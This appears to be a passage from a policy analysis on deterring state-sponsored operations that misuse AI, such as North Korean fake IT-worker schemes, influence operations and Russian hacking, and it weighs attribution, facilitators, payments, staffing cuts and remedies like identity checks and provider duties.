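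It is too early to say how much these measures have reduced the scheme. North Korea's IT revenue fell slightly in 2024, but most of the measures came later, and there is no comparable figure for 2025. CSIS says some workers moved their operations to Europe in late 2024 as US enforcement increased, and that new ways of hiding have repeatedly appeared soon after sanctions. In June 2025 an FBI official told reporters that the scheme seemed "more pervasive than ever", though investigators also find more cases when they search harder. Researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be brief, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

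### Why smaller teams may be harder to deter

The threat of arrest deters a state less when it has only a few operators and keeps them inside its borders. Anthropic found only one Claude user in the operation linked to UAE officials, so even a successful prosecution might have one defendant.

Exposure also does less damage to an operation that is easy to rebuild. Operators can use the doctrine file they wrote for Claude to brief a new employee too. The Russian hackers whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard used AI to choose and register internet domains and set up the servers that sent their phishing emails. If investigators take down those servers, the hackers can replace them without weeks of work by an engineer.

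Hired firms make punishment harder by hiding the sponsor. Anthropic could name LKM and BBS Bilisim, but did not establish who had paid them. If a government fined either firm, the sponsor might lose only its deposit and could then hire a competitor.

All three arguments are strongest for influence operations. A North Korean operator's persona takes more work to rebuild than a fake news site because it requires a job, a laptop at a facilitator's address and a bank account for the wages.

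### Skill as a clue to the sponsor

Punishing a state for an operation first requires attributing the operation to it. Investigators used to treat great technical skill as a sign that a state was involved, but Anthropic now considers this sign unreliable. In its 2026 cases, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in ways that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

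Suppose one intrusion in ten is the work of a state, and state intrusions are 20 times as likely as others to show great skill. Great skill in an intrusion then raises the chance that a state is responsible from 10 to 69 percent. If language models spread skill so widely that state intrusions are only twice as likely to show it, the chance rises only to 18 percent.

Other clues can make up for the loss. If the choice of victims is 20 times as likely for a state as for anyone else, combining it with the weakened evidence of skill gives an 82 percent probability that a state was responsible, provided the two clues are independent. Anthropic used this kind of evidence in the Midnight Blizzard case. The hackers scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. One of them spoke Russian, and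 their methods resembled those of earlier Russian espionage. Criminals described in the same report, by contrast, stole customer data and demanded ransoms.

When a state steals money, its choice of victims is weaker evidence of who sponsored the operation, because criminals want money too. Uncertain attribution is a smaller problem for deterrence by denial than for deterrence by punishment. For example, an employer can reject an applicant with a forged passport without knowing who sent them.

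### Why facilitators and payments still matter

The opposing argument is that a language model cannot replace the people and services that governments find easiest to act against. Facilitators in the United States can go to prison, and operators in North Korea depend on them more than operators abroad do. A facilitator facing nine years in prison may also agree to testify. North Korean teams seem to recognise this danger. According to the FBI notice that Greig quotes, they have paid people to intimidate laptop farm operators at their homes.

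Payments are another weak point. The company that issues Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, can freeze balances. The monitoring team thinks North Koreans may avoid platforms known for cooperating with the police. But other platforms can take their place. Huione Pay, a Cambodian payment company, handled cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers. After three governments complained, Cambodia's central bank refused to renew the company's licence, but Huione Pay kept operating. In October 2025 the United States cut the company's parent group off from the US financial system.

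As 38 North complained, the monitoring team's report does not show how the scheme's payment channels connect. From that report alone, it is hard to tell whether sanctioning a currency dealer in Vietnam closes a channel or moves the business to another dealer.

It also seems plausible that a small team loses more when police catch one member. An arrest removes 10% of a team of ten, but 0.25% of a team of 400. How much this matters depends on how long it takes to replace the person. A small team may stop work if the person who built its software is arrested, but it can easily replace a clerk who pastes instructions into a chatbot.

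There is no good test of this yet. In most of the documented AI cases, a provider banned an account and nobody announced an arrest. A ban cuts off a team's access to one model but leaves its staff in place, and in Mali it also left the surveillance platform running.

The cases suggest that the threat of punishment can still deter fake employment schemes, which need many facilitators in countries that prosecute them, but does little to deter influence operations that one official or a hired firm can run. Those operations are easier to deter by denial, because most of them already struggle to find an audience.

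### Fewer people looking for foreign influence

Investigators are also limited by manpower. In the United States, the State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked foreign propaganda until December 2024, when Congress let its mandate expire. The department reorganised it into a new office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025 (KSL, *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*).

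Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans and wasting public money. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the original centre an "assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Democrats replied that the closure would leave the field to Russia and China.

The department put all 40 of the office's staff on leave a month after dismissing about 80 contractors, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*. Together they numbered about 120, two fifths as many as the operators one Chinese province reportedly had.

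In spring 2026 Rubio gave part of the job to embassies. A cable told them to expose hostile campaigns, recruit local influencers to carry American messages and coordinate with the military's psychological operations unit (Uren, 2026, *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*). It also recommended unspecified AI tools and Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add corrections to posts.

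Uren, who had dealt with the old centre and thought it did useful work, doubts that this can replace it. Community Notes checks individual claims but does not find the network of accounts behind them. A note appears only if users with different views agree on it, so fake accounts can block one by faking disagreement. Embassy staff also have other work. AI tools could help them read and translate more posts, but somebody still has to connect the posts to a sponsor.

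Uren argues that the closure left detection mostly to private companies, some of which don't care about it. Companies that do care can remove accounts and publish what they find, but they can't charge anyone with a crime or impose sanctions. A government needs its own analysts to check the companies' evidence before it takes those steps. In October 2025 the department was reportedly considering reviving some of its old offices.

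### Comparing the remedies

Measures against an operation work best when they make it use more of something it cannot easily get. Language models have made text easy to produce, so measures that only force operators to write more should have little effect.

| Remedy | What it makes scarcer | How operators can respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | Genuine documents and faces | Pay a local person to pass the check |
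| Duties on AI providers | Access to the best commercial models | Use an open-weight model or stolen access |
| Sanctions on hired firms | Banks, suppliers and customers | Start a new company or hire another |
| Public exposure | Trusted outlets and established audiences | Create new sites and personas |

Identity checks are the most promising remedy for fake employment. Some applicants will still get through, because facilitators already appear on camera and even give fingerprints, but each facilitator has to be paid. In the cell that Nisos infiltrated, a local partner who posed as the employee took half the salary. If every employer's checks forced teams to use such partners, North Korea would earn much less from the same number of jobs.

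Strict checks can also hurt honest applicants. The FBI warns employers against using lists of suspicious names, which can block qualified people and victims of identity theft. It recommends combining several weak signals instead. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are fake, and a single check flags 60 percent of the fakes and 10 percent of honest applicants. That check will flag six fakes and 99 honest people. An employer who uses three such checks, each independent of the others, and investigates only applicants who fail at least two will catch six or seven fakes and flag about 28 honest people. The gain disappears if one hired stand-in with real documents can pass all three checks.

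Employers also need a reason to report what they find. CSIS says many don't report because they fear lawsuits and losing customers. It proposes that South Korea protect companies that promptly report suspicious workers and raise fines for companies that knowingly or negligently hire North Koreans, or that fail to report warning signs in time. Punishing every company that has hired a North Korean would give companies a reason to hide their mistakes.

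A government could also require AI providers to verify their customers or report suspected state operations. Verification would make it harder for one person to open 29 accounts, and reporting would give investigators evidence that providers now share by choice. But Musser's cost model suggests that monitoring adds little to the cost of propaganda when operators can switch to a good open-weight model. These requirements would matter more for hacking if the best commercial models remain much better at it than open-weight models.

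Sanctions on hired firms would target the intermediary that gives a state deniability. LKM and BBS Bilisim have names, offices and presumably bank accounts, which makes them easier to punish than an anonymous operator. Their staff could start again under another name with the same prompts, so sanctions on the owners would probably stay effective longer than sanctions on the company. A government could also be more reluctant to hire a firm if it knew the firm's records might end up in court.

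Public exposure does the most damage to assets that take years to build. The operation behind DC Weekly set up similar sites soon after journalists exposed it, and the Internet Research Agency kept growing after reporters named its leaders. A radio station with an established audience or an academic with a good reputation is much harder to replace. Exposure may also embarrass a government that cares about its reputation abroad, but North Korea has little reputation to lose.
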